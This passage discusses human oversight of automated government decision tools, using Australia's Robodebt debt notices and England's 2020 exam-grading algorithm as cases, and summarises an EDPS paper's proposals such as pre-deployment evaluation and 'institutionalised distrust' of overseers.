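Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that targets rewarded the number issued, and many went out without a proper review. Because human review was already required, another rule requiring it would not have helped, but limiting the targets or testing whether reviewers caught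 wrong debts might have.

People who advise on a tool's design can also lack authority. In 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower results than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. This case may be closer to a policy unit's situation, because the disputed choices were in the method and checking individual grades could not have settled them.

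The EDPS paper recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, citing Green, and calls for standard measures of how well overseers perform, but it offers neither a legal interpretation nor an official policy position. It also describes Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", under which agencies would assume that overseers can be biased or mistaken. Agencies would justify each tool in writing, rotate overseers, have several people share decisions, publish the results of oversight tests and let those affected go to court.
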